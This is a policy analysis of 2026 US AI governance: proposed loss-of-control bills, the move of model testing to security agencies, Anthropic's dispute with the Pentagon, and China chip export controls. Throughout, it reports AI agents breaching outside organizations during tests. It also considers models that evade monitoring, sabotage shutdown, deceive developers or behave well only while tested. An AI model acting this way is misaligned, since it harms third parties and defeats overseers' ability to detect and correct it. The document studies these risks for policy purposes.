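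Other disclosures followed. Anthropic said at the end of July that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests, the Anadolu Agency reported. The UK institute later found that agents in one of its own cyber tests had acted against real targets.

Lawmakers described the OpenAI models almost as if they were fugitives. Democratic Representative Ted Lieu said that powerful AI systems can "go rogue" or "even resist human intervention", according to MLex's *US Reps. Lieu, Moran introduce AI 'kill switch' bill* (2026). A commentary in the Los Angeles Times, *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026), complained that the official response was much milder, treating acts that would have been felonies for a person as a mistake to learn from.

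### What the incidents changed in Congress

On July 23, in the week of OpenAI's disclosure, Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), and Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Work on both bills began before the disclosure, so the incident did not produce them. The text of the Kill Switch Act has a drafting date of July 13, and the FRONTIER Act grew out of the draft that its sponsors had released in early June. Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal had proposed federal tests for loss of control in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, ten months before the disclosure. The incident brought these bills attention and perhaps votes, but some legislators in both parties already wanted a federal law on loss of control.

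Their supporters did not rely on national security language either. In the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House AI kill switch bill unveiled*, Moran spoke of "making sure humans keep the capability to control the technology we build". Mark Beall, president of the advocacy group AI Policy Network, argued that "brakes are the reason cars go fast", according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* cited both protection from catastrophe and American competitiveness. When Hawley presented the evaluation bill, he mentioned national security in the same sentence as civil liberties and labor protections, according to FedScoop. Democratic Representative Sam Liccardo came closest to describing misalignment directly when he told Saxena that his priority was catastrophic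 risk, including AI systems that pursue objectives their operators did not intend.

Legislators have turned to security institutions while their allies still talk about control and catastrophe. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, and it has kept that vocabulary. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* praises the bill of that name for targeting the failures most likely to cause "civilizational catastrophe". Yet the bill would have the Energy Department run classified tests, which is how governments handle weapons. The Kill Switch Act similarly gives its main power to the homeland security secretary, who would have to consult the director of national intelligence.

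The incidents therefore helped make loss of control a security matter without advocates having to rename it. The National Security Agency and CISA helped write October's voluntary practices for agents that get around their controls. But governments were responding mainly to the break-ins. Crowell & Moring's overview of the next Congress discusses the agents' breaches under cybersecurity and puts the safety of frontier models under a separate heading. If OpenAI's agents had cheated without leaving the test environment, the fault in the models would have been much the same, but no other company would have suffered and Congress would probably have paid little attention.

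### What the three bills cover

The FRONTIER Act would apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, who would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about a "critical safety incident". The term covers unauthorized access to a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, and certain kinds of deception by the model. The bill doesn't define loss of control. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, notes that three of these four kinds of incident require no harm, and interprets the bill as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment.

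The government's power to stop a model has a much higher threshold. The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use only after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". That is a present or impending risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have helped with a weapon, acted without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or serious crime, or evaded its developer's or user's control. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The secretary could renew a final order only with a fresh finding, and would have to justify an order at a hearing if the developer asked for one.

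These emergency orders would also become the only way federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That limit matters because the executive branch already has other tools, such as the export controls the Commerce Department used in June 2026 to temporarily block access to new Anthropic models (Roll Call, *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act would give a president clearer power over dangerous models but require more procedure to use it.

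The Kill Switch Act would let the government act at a lower level of harm, but only after an incident. Ten deaths or $100 million in damage from unintended conduct would be enough. So would sabotage of a shutdown, concealment from a monitoring system, or pursuit of a goal the developer or operator did not intend, even if nobody was hurt. Companies would have to maintain the technical means to shut their systems down, and could be fined up to $20 million a day for defying an order.

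However, the Kill Switch Act excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws. The exclusion is sensible, since testers should be able to provoke bad behavior without triggering a federal shutdown. But the sponsors were promoting the bill as an answer to the Hugging Face intrusion, which it may not cover because the intrusion began in a structured test. OpenAI could argue that the exclusion applied, and the government could reply that the test ended when the agents reached another company's systems.

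Hawley and Blumenthal's evaluation bill has the broadest definition of loss of control. It includes cases where a system behaves contrary to its instructions, operates beyond its intended scope or pursues goals its designers did not intend. Read literally, this would cover many ordinary software faults. To release an advanced model, developers would have to take part in federal testing and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. The bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that cooperated could release a model that had done badly. The program would also end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, so it could lapse as the chemical security program did.

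| Hazard | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | AI Kill Switch Act | Evaluation bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to model weights | Developers must report it | Covered only if the model itself gains access | Not listed, though testers assess the risk that adversaries will turn models into weapons |
| Deception by a model | Developers must report it if it subverts their controls and materially raises catastrophic risk | Counts as an incident if the model hides something from monitoring or shutdown systems | Testers look for it, and attempts count |
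| Models used only inside the company | Reports, outside reviews and emergency orders apply | Unclear, because a company qualifies only through AI it offers to others | Testing applies, but the ban concerns only release |
| AI systems that build their successors | No specific duty | Not mentioned | The Energy Department must report on it to Congress |
| When the government can stop a model | Imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage | After an incident | It can only block release by developers that refuse testing |

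Internal use matters because companies can use a new model on their own code and research long before they sell it. A misaligned model used this way could weaken the systems meant to monitor it without any customer seeing. The FRONTIER Act covers this better than the other two bills. It would normally require large developers to send the Commerce Department a summary of the risks from internal use every three months. However, its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity, so the bill would do little about a military system that failed during lawful use.

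### Containment and the autumn rewrite

After the intrusion, some Democrats wanted the FRONTIER Act to deal with escapes more directly. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language on containment and have the committee work on the bill in September. By mid-September, Saxena reports, Obernolte was hoping for a hearing in November.

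Containment means keeping a model inside the systems where its developer has put it. A duty to contain would apply before anything went wrong, whereas an emergency order has to wait for an imminent catastrophe. The duty also suits the security frame because it resembles securing a laboratory that handles dangerous viruses. But containment tries to limit what a model can reach, not change its aims, so it would be little help with a model that a company has deliberately connected to its customers' systems.

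On November 19 Trahan released a summary of a larger rewrite. The July version would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers in the areas the federal law covered. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the rewrite would let stricter state laws stand, and that Trahan had not yet released the full text ten days after the summary. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the rewrite would also widen incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

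The rewrite would fill the clearest gap in the July bill, but it might lose the bill its Republican co-author, Obernolte, who had not signed on to the changes. Without him, the bill would look more like a Democratic cause. His reasons may have little to do with misalignment. The technology industry had wanted a single national standard, and the new treatment of state laws would deny it one.

Rules on recursive self-improvement would also be difficult to enforce. The Institute for Security and Technology says that metrics for it do not yet exist. Congress can require an audit by a certain date, but auditors would still need an agreed way to distinguish ordinary coding help from a system that is largely designing its own successor.

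### Misalignment that produces no attack

The bills work best when a model does something dramatic. Suppose 60 companies let the same AI system manage their purchasing, and it learns to make its results look good in ways that cost each company $20 million, or $1.2 billion in total. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power probably would not apply, because no single incident passes $1 billion and the system has not attacked anyone or escaped. The Kill Switch Act might apply if officials added the losses together or classed the system's behavior as the pursuit of an unintended goal. Someone would first have to trace the losses to the system.

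The reporting duties in both bills depend on the developer detecting an incident. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour period would start when a developer learned enough to believe an incident had occurred, and the Kill Switch Act's 15-day period would start when a company became aware of one. A model that successfully deceived its developer would trigger neither duty. It might also help train its successor and pass on the same flaw, and there would be no break-in for a security agency to investigate.

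The evaluation bill has a better chance of finding such a model, since its testers would look for deception before any harm occurred. But a model that recognizes a test may behave well until the test is over, and outside researchers could not check the classified results for this.

The FRONTIER Act's most useful provision for addressing hidden misalignment may be its undramatic requirement that the largest developers hire licensed outside reviewers. The reviewers would examine developers' safety practices, including those for internal models, and report at least every six months, whether or not an incident had occurred. But they would judge companies by how well they reduced catastrophic risk as the bill defines it, so harm that accumulates slowly could still fall outside the reviews. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this kind of review and supports the bill, wants the government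 to be able to make companies fix gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". Such powers resemble ordinary safety inspection, and their sponsors would have to win support for them without being able to cite an attack.

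## Placing AI safety work in defense, intelligence and energy agencies

If AI testing is a national security matter, a president has good reason to give it to a national security agency. The US testing center belongs to a civilian department, but in June 2026 Trump assigned important parts of the testing to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's classified networks. Advocates who want AI safety work to last might welcome this because presidents of both parties keep and fund their intelligence agencies, though a long-lived agency can still shape the safety work to fit its other purposes.

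### What a security agency can offer

To test whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, evaluators have to recognize correct answers, many of which are classified. According to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide for technical experts considering federal jobs, the Energy Department's weapons laboratories at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia have the classified facilities and weapons expertise. The department's laboratories also run some of the world's most powerful supercomputers and were the first to host frontier models in classified settings. The NSA has one of the government's largest groups of cyber specialists.

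Intelligence agencies also collect information on what foreign governments and terrorist groups are attempting. Their evaluators can use this information to test whether a model provides the specific help a real attacker lacks, while civilian testers without it have to guess what that help would be.

Another attraction is money, since Congress funds defense far more generously than the Commerce Department's center. But AI testers have to compete with an agency's other work for funding, so a stable budget for the agency doesn't guarantee one for them. Some security bodies also have few staff. Horizon notes that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which led much of the drafting of the June 2026 order, had only a few dozen people and had recently lost some who worked on AI.

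A civilian center can borrow much of this expertise, as the Commerce center does through the TRAINS taskforce, so the case for moving the work depends mostly on money and on whether security agencies will keep lending their experts to a body they don't control.

### What the work can lose

Secrecy is the most obvious drawback. According to the Wall Street Journal story on the halt to the center's publications, carried by Hindustan Times, analysts doubted the government would keep sharing findings with the public and other researchers if security agencies gained more control. The agencies also have fewer people they can hire, because many AI researchers are not American citizens and ordinarily can't get a security clearance.

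Companies may also cooperate less with security agencies. AI analysts told the Journal that developers might worry that security officials would judge a model risky and slow its release. Horizon reports that OpenAI and others argued for a civilian agency to do the evaluations. Companies have an interest in a lenient tester, so their preference doesn't settle the question, but voluntary testing depends on their cooperation.

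A defense agency also wants to use the technology it is testing. An evaluator who finds that a model sometimes deceives its operators may delay a program that her own director has promised to deliver. This conflict is limited because an army that buys an unreliable system will suffer when it fails. But a buyer mainly asks whether a model will work on the buyer's own missions, and has less reason to ask what the model might do in a hospital or inside the company that built it.

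### The order of June 2

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), created a process for testing commercial models before release. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities and set a threshold. The NSA's director decides which models exceed the threshold and therefore count as "covered frontier models".

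The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether a model it is building would be covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose those partners. This part of the order does not permit a compulsory license or approval before release.

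Industry pressure seems to have shaped these terms. A May draft allowed the government up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The signed version also added the commerce secretary to the officials whom the three agencies must consult. Horizon cites reports that David Sacks, by then an outside adviser, intervened to delay an earlier version and that White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles pushed for the voluntary approach.

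Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as voluntary in form but says it builds significant institutions in the form of classified benchmarks and a pre-release review period. These could help the testing last. A later president could revoke the order in a day, but the NSA would still have the tests and people who know how to run them. However, developers could withdraw just as quickly, and the order gives the government no means of stopping them.

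The threshold concerns only hacking. It would not cover a model that excelled at designing pathogens or deceived its operators but had no unusual cyber skills. This is narrower than the Commerce center's mandate, which includes biological and chemical risks, and it reflects the alarm in spring 2026 over the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. Horizon mentions that Dean Ball expects biology to have a similar moment, which others doubt, and suggests that different agencies would then take the lead. The order gives no role to the Energy Department, which has the weapons laboratories.

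### The memorandum that followed

Three days later Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers the government's own use of AI for defense and intelligence and rescinds and replaces Biden's 2024 memorandum on the same subject. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dates the signing to June 5, though some accounts give June 6. Trump had left Biden's memorandum in place for more than sixteen months, but its national security framing did not prevent him from rescinding it.

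| | Order of June 2 | Memorandum of June 5 |
|---|---|---|
| AI concerned | Commercial models with advanced hacking abilities | AI that national security agencies use |
| Testing | Treasury, NSA and CISA develop a classified benchmark, and the NSA's director decides which models are covered | The NSA's director and the director of national intelligence propose standard test methods |
| Compulsory for | No developer | Agencies, and suppliers through their contracts |
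| National Cyber Director | Consulted on the benchmark and framework | Reviews the test methods before publication |
| Energy Department | No role | Computing facilities, a possible AI test range, and help for companies in securing their models |
| Commerce Department | Consulted, through NIST | Not mentioned |

The document never mentions the Commerce Department, so the omission of the department's center is wider than the Wall Street Journal's account suggested. It in fact has no section specifically about threats. In the closest passage, the director of national intelligence is told to prioritize collecting and analyzing information on foreign AI that threatens the United States. That task overlaps with work on foreign models assigned to the center in 2025.

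The memorandum may omit the center because it covers military and intelligence systems and has little need to mention a civilian standards agency, although Biden's earlier memorandum covered similar ground and gave the center a leading role. The center remained involved despite the omission. Horizon observed later in June that Commerce had become more central again, and the center worked with the NSA and CISA on October's practices for AI agents.

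The memorandum also bears on misalignment, since it requires agencies to ensure that their AI is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Steerability means the ability to shape a system's internal behavior so that it pursues given objectives, and controllability means the ability to monitor and correct it. Agencies must prioritize research on all four qualities, but only if Congress provides the money. Much of the work alignment researchers want to do would fit these definitions. But a system that met them could still be dangerous if the people steering it had harmful aims.

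### The Super Intelligence Force and a Pentagon committee

In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of the new Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates AI policy across the government. His vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor of the federal personnel office. Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the force has no statutory authority. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New 'Super Intelligence Force' On AI* connects Clayton's appointment to a Washington Post report that intelligence agencies had sought a larger role in evaluating advanced models.

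The force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that this started a 120-day work period, which would end on February 12, 2027. The force's members asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The last subject could include misalignment. The force's own report to Trump should also cover civil liberties and the effects of excessive regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

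Michael is to build a system for developers to report hacks, jailbreaks and other problems to the government. The charter reportedly raises the possibility of making these reports compulsory, but the first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The first case for the intelligence chief's task force was a problem in a company's own product rather than an attack, involving an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

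The force has also worked on the voluntary accord that six companies signed in September. On December 3 officials met with the signatories, who agreed to announce by the end of the year how they would monitor "the alignment of models around critical areas", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Clayton, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, has cited financial regulators' methods of managing risk as a model. An intelligence chief can evidently take an interest in ordinary corporate safety work, but that interest may be Clayton's own, and the next director could drop it. Democratic Representative Lori Trahan criticized the force for lacking a durable strategy authorized by Congress.

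Congress had already told the Pentagon, in the defense bill for fiscal year 2026, to form a smaller body called the AI Futures Steering Committee by April 2026. The committee is supposed to examine systems more advanced than today's, including artificial general intelligence, which would match people across most kinds of mental work. It must consider how the armed forces should adopt and oversee such systems, and report to Congress by the end of January 2027. The committee has firmer legal standing than Clayton's force because it is required by statute. But the same law ends it on December 31, 2027, so unless Congress extends it, no incoming president will have to decide whether to keep it.

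### Whether security work accepts more risk

Heidy Khlaaf, who feared that evaluators would approve defense AI too easily, developed the point with her AI Now Institute colleague West in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025). They discuss risk thresholds, the levels of risk above which somebody has to act. They argue that engineers set demanding thresholds for nuclear and defense systems during the Cold War, and that people who cite an AI race with China are now lowering them.

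Their main historical example is Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on commercial nuclear power. Starr proposed that nuclear power should cause no more than about one death a year for every 10,000 people exposed. He thought engineers should estimate risks and elected institutions should decide which were acceptable. He also observed that military organizations and autocracies tend to focus on the survival of the group, whereas democracies give more weight to harm to individuals.

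Khlaaf and West argue that no government has set a threshold for AI, so companies and AI safety organizations have filled the gap. These groups use established terms such as "red-teaming" and "safety case" more loosely, which can make a system appear to have passed tests it hasn't. The armed forces may then adopt AI that safety engineers would ordinarily reject. Because military standards influence civilian ones, the lower threshold could spread to systems the public uses.

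The Pentagon's safety standard, MIL-STD-882, supports the first part of this argument. Engineers have to eliminate hazards where they can and reduce the rest. They rate each remaining risk by how severe and how likely the harm is, and more senior officials have to accept the larger ones. Software failures are hard to predict, so for software, engineers assess how much control the program has over something dangerous. An AI model that could fire a weapon without a person's approval would need the most rigorous work.

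The June memorandum does not cancel that standard, and Trump ordered "rigorous" testing. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, therefore counts the memorandum among signs of greater caution. EPIC, a privacy group, thinks it removes guardrails and only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. The text gives some support to both views. Agencies must test models, but they must also give staff the most advanced ones "without delay", and the memorandum sets no level of harm that would stop a deployment.

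The evidence so far supports a weaker claim than Khlaaf and West's. Trump has not lowered a stated threshold for military AI, but he has left agencies to choose one while pressing them to move quickly. Their test methods would show how they chose, but the agencies may classify those methods. Khlaaf and West are also less convincing about AI safety organizations in general. Their criticism fits people who want faster military adoption to keep ahead of China, but MIRI and similar groups cite the risk of extinction as a reason for much stricter limits.

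### Anthropic's limits as a supply chain risk

The Pentagon had already used security powers against a developer that restricted how its AI could be used. Klare recounts that in contract talks in February 2026, Anthropic insisted that the department not use its Claude models to run autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that only the Pentagon could set the rules for how it used AI. On March 3 he declared the company a supply chain risk under two laws, which also let the government bar its products from defense contractors' work.

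Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results on the same facts. In August a federal court in California struck down the designation under the first law. It also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law, two to one. Anthropic had challenged that ruling by mid-November, but the designation remained in force.

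The difference came largely from the wording of the laws. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the first law concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system, while the second covers "any person". The appeals court therefore decided that a supplier could be a risk without hostile intent, though the dissenting judge disagreed. The majority also excused the Pentagon's failure to follow required procedures as harmless.

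The appeals court's deference helped the government. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the judges asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable and resolved ambiguities in the government's favor because national security was involved. But the California ruling shows that a national security justification can fail when the statute is narrow or the government punishes speech.

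The appeal included evidence that Claude had refused to answer some researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. Developers regard refusing a dangerous request as a safeguard that works, but the Pentagon and the court saw the same behavior as a reason to think the product might fail.

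The Pentagon has a serious argument. Elected governments, unlike private companies, are accountable for how they use force, and a commander can't plan around a supplier that may object halfway through a mission. This justifies buying from another company. It is a weaker reason to restrict what other contractors can use, although the appeals court accepted that the Pentagon had shown there was no milder option. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could now use the law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs.

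Trump's June memorandum applied the Pentagon's position more widely. Agencies must make sure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. They must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, unless they grant a waiver of up to a year. The first requirement is hard to reconcile with the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to keep the means to shut down their systems. Both rules could probably apply to military AI only if the government controlled the switch.

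The dispute also makes the NSA a less neutral tester. The agency is part of the Defense Department, and the NSA director decides whether Anthropic's next model counts as a covered frontier model. Michael, who is building the system for reporting incidents, works for the same department. Anthropic would have to give its unreleased models and reports of its failures to officials whose department had excluded the company. This gives any developer in a contract dispute a reason to share less, even if the officials would not misuse what they receive.

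### The Atomic Energy Commission

The United States has combined promotion and safety in one agency before. Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 and put nuclear weapons and research under its civilian control. From 1954 the commission was also responsible for encouraging private companies to build nuclear power plants and for licensing those plants. Critics said it played down safety problems that might slow the industry. In hearings in the early 1970s, some of the commission's own experts expressed doubts about reactors' emergency cooling systems.

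Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety, and a separate agency, which later became part of the Energy Department, took over research and weapons. Supporters of a civilian AI tester can draw the lesson that officials responsible for getting a technology into use should not also decide whether it is safe enough.

The comparison has several weaknesses. The commission could refuse to license a reactor, but the NSA can't stop a company from releasing a model, so if the NSA were too lenient, the harm would come mainly from false reassurance. The Pentagon doesn't have the commission's duty to build up an industry, and as a customer it has an interest in products that work. Nuclear power grew out of a government program that controlled the fuel and the knowledge, while private companies build frontier models and know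 more about them than the government does.

The 1974 split also did little to change the oversight of nuclear weapons work, the part of the nuclear program that most resembles military AI. The new regulator licensed civilian power plants, but the weapons complex continued to oversee its own safety. In 1988 Congress created an outside board to monitor the weapons sites, but the board could only recommend changes, not order them. The precedent therefore supports an independent tester for commercial models much more than it suggests Congress would let one supervise the Pentagon's AI.

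Nuclear regulation has lasted for half a century since the split, under presidents of both parties. It is established by statute, and the regulator can refuse a license. H.R. 9363, which would make the Commerce center permanent, would give the center a statute but no licensing power.

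## Whether measures aimed at China have lasted

Republicans and Democrats both want the United States to stay ahead of China, so if national security framing helps any measures last, it should help those aimed at China. The best known are the controls on selling advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, which have been through one change of party in the White House, in January 2025. Trump kept the controls, but his administration has since both loosened and tightened them, defending the changes in each direction as good for the American position against China.

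### Chip rules that needed constant repair

In October 2022 the Biden administration began requiring licenses to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, said the aim was to limit China's ability to buy or make chips "critical for military advantage". According to the bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act, which Trump signed in 2018 as part of that year's defense bill. The statute is secure, but a president can use it to relax controls as well as impose them.

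The 2022 rules applied to chips that were both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers versions with slower connections. In October 2023 the bureau replaced the connection speed test with one for performance density, which is processing power relative to a chip's size. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* reports that the bureau also extended license requirements to 43 countries, to stop buyers from routing chips to China through intermediaries. The bureau said it wanted the controls to "remain durable", meaning hard to evade. Nvidia then designed another chip for China, the H20, that stayed within the new limits.

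Chip controls lose their effect unless officials keep updating them, so they can weaken even under a new president who accepts the reason for them and leaves their text unchanged.

### A rule that existed for 22 months without effect

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule a week before it left office. The rule would have capped chip sales to most countries and required licenses to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) lists 18 allies and partners that could have bought chips without a license. Companies with a general authorization to build data centers worldwide would have had to keep at least 75 percent of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied and partner countries.

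The bureau abandoned the rule in May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, but did not formally rescind it until November 2026. Even then, it kept a few of the rule's provisions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that these included an exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of a rule on chips made abroad with American technology.

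### Reversals on the H20 and H200

The Trump administration banned sales of Nvidia's H20 chips to China in April 2025, reversed the ban in July and began issuing licenses in August, according to The Daily Star's *US licenses Nvidia to export chips to China*. Nvidia had warned that the restrictions would cost it $8 billion in sales in one quarter, and its chief executive Jensen Huang met Trump two days before the news of the licenses.

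In December 2025 Trump went further and agreed to sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip. The apparent reasoning, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, was that bans had encouraged Chinese companies to develop their own chips, and that selling them a chip one generation behind Nvidia's best might slow that effort without giving up the American lead.

The bureau put the decision into a rule the following month. Officials had previously presumed they would refuse H200 licenses, but would now judge each application separately. Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) lists the conditions. Sellers had to certify that American customers had enough supply, that the buyer had adequate security procedures, and that an independent laboratory in the United States had tested the chips.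 Because the chips had to pass through the United States on their way to China, the government could also collect a 25 percent tariff on them.

### What the government allowed and what companies shipped

In November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the 2018 act to publish licensing records that are normally confidential. Vishal Mathur gives the number of approvals as 879,868 in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*.

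| Chips and period | What the US government allowed | What companies shipped to China |
|---|---|---|
| H20, April to July 2025 | No sales | None under license |
| H20, from August 2025 | Licensed sales | Unclear when licensing began |
| H200 and AMD equivalents, December 2025 to May 2026 | 879,868 chips, of 3.4 million requested | None by May 11, 2026 |
| H200, July 2026 | Licensed sales | "Minimal exports", according to a Commerce official |
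| H200, November 2026 | Licensed sales | Nvidia had stopped shipping |
| Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation | No sales | None legally, but Chinese companies could rent them abroad |

The July figure comes from testimony by Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at the Commerce Department, reported in AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* reports that Nvidia said it had stopped shipping. According to the same article, the approved buyers included Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, all on the Pentagon's list of companies it believes the Chinese military backs.

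Counting the approvals as deliveries therefore greatly overstates how much computing power China gained. But the approvals are still evidence against the durability of the controls. American officials had cleared about a quarter of what companies asked to sell, including large orders for firms on the Pentagon's list. The chips stayed out of China for other reasons, which probably included the strict license terms and Beijing's reluctance to let its companies depend on Nvidia. Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese regulators were considering import limits within days of Trump's announcement. If Beijing had welcomed the chips, several hundred thousand might have entered China under the remaining American rules.

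### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips could rent time on them in other countries. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips. The Diffusion Rule might have restricted this trade, but the administration had dropped it without replacing it.

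The replacement took effect on November 19, 2026. Exporters now need a license if they know their chips are going to a data center that will give companies headquartered in China, or in other countries under an American arms embargo, more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 or H200 scores about 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 750 of these chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. Data centers already over the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for chips sent to Brazil and the four Southeast Asian countries, unless the recipient is an American company.

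The rule had effects within days. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms* reports that Samsung and TSMC halted some shipments to Chinese customers, and that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI canceled a $150 million lease of Blackwell chips. However, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the bureau will consider licenses case by case, so a more permissive official could approve the same leases without changing the rule.

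The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. The bureau had earlier advised companies that export controls did not cover providing computing power as a service, and it had supported a bill that would let it regulate such services. WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), takes this as a sign that officials had thought they needed a new law. The firm also sees evidence of a split within the government, because the bureau announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. Days later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Nvidia's exports to China needed no further restrictions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026).

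### Two ways to beat China

Framing AI as a rivalry with China commits a government to competing but leaves open which policies it should adopt. Hardly anyone in the dispute over chips argues that the United States should stop competing. In January 2026 Mast's House Foreign Affairs Committee debated his AI OVERWATCH Act, which would restrict chip exports to China and let Congress block individual licenses. Mast said the chips were about "the future of military warfare". David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, endorsed a post claiming that the bill would make it harder for Trump to position the country favorably against China. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that Mast presented the bill as support for Trump's existing limits. The committee approved the bill 42 to 2.

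A former member of Congress argues for selling chips to China in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). In 1998 he voted to treat commercial satellites as munitions, after reports that American companies had helped China improve its rockets. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of American export rules. He fears the same result with chips, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

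The precedent is a warning that controls can push customers toward suppliers Washington can't influence. But the Huawei figures don't show that selling would have worked better. Huawei grew during months when Washington was approving H200s and almost none were arriving, so Beijing's preference for Chinese chips may have contributed as much to its growth as American restrictions did. Withholding chips limits what Chinese developers can do now, while selling them might prolong China's dependence on American suppliers. The better choice depends on how fast Chinese factories can expand and how much a temporary lead in AI is worth, and people who share the goal of beating China can still disagree about both.

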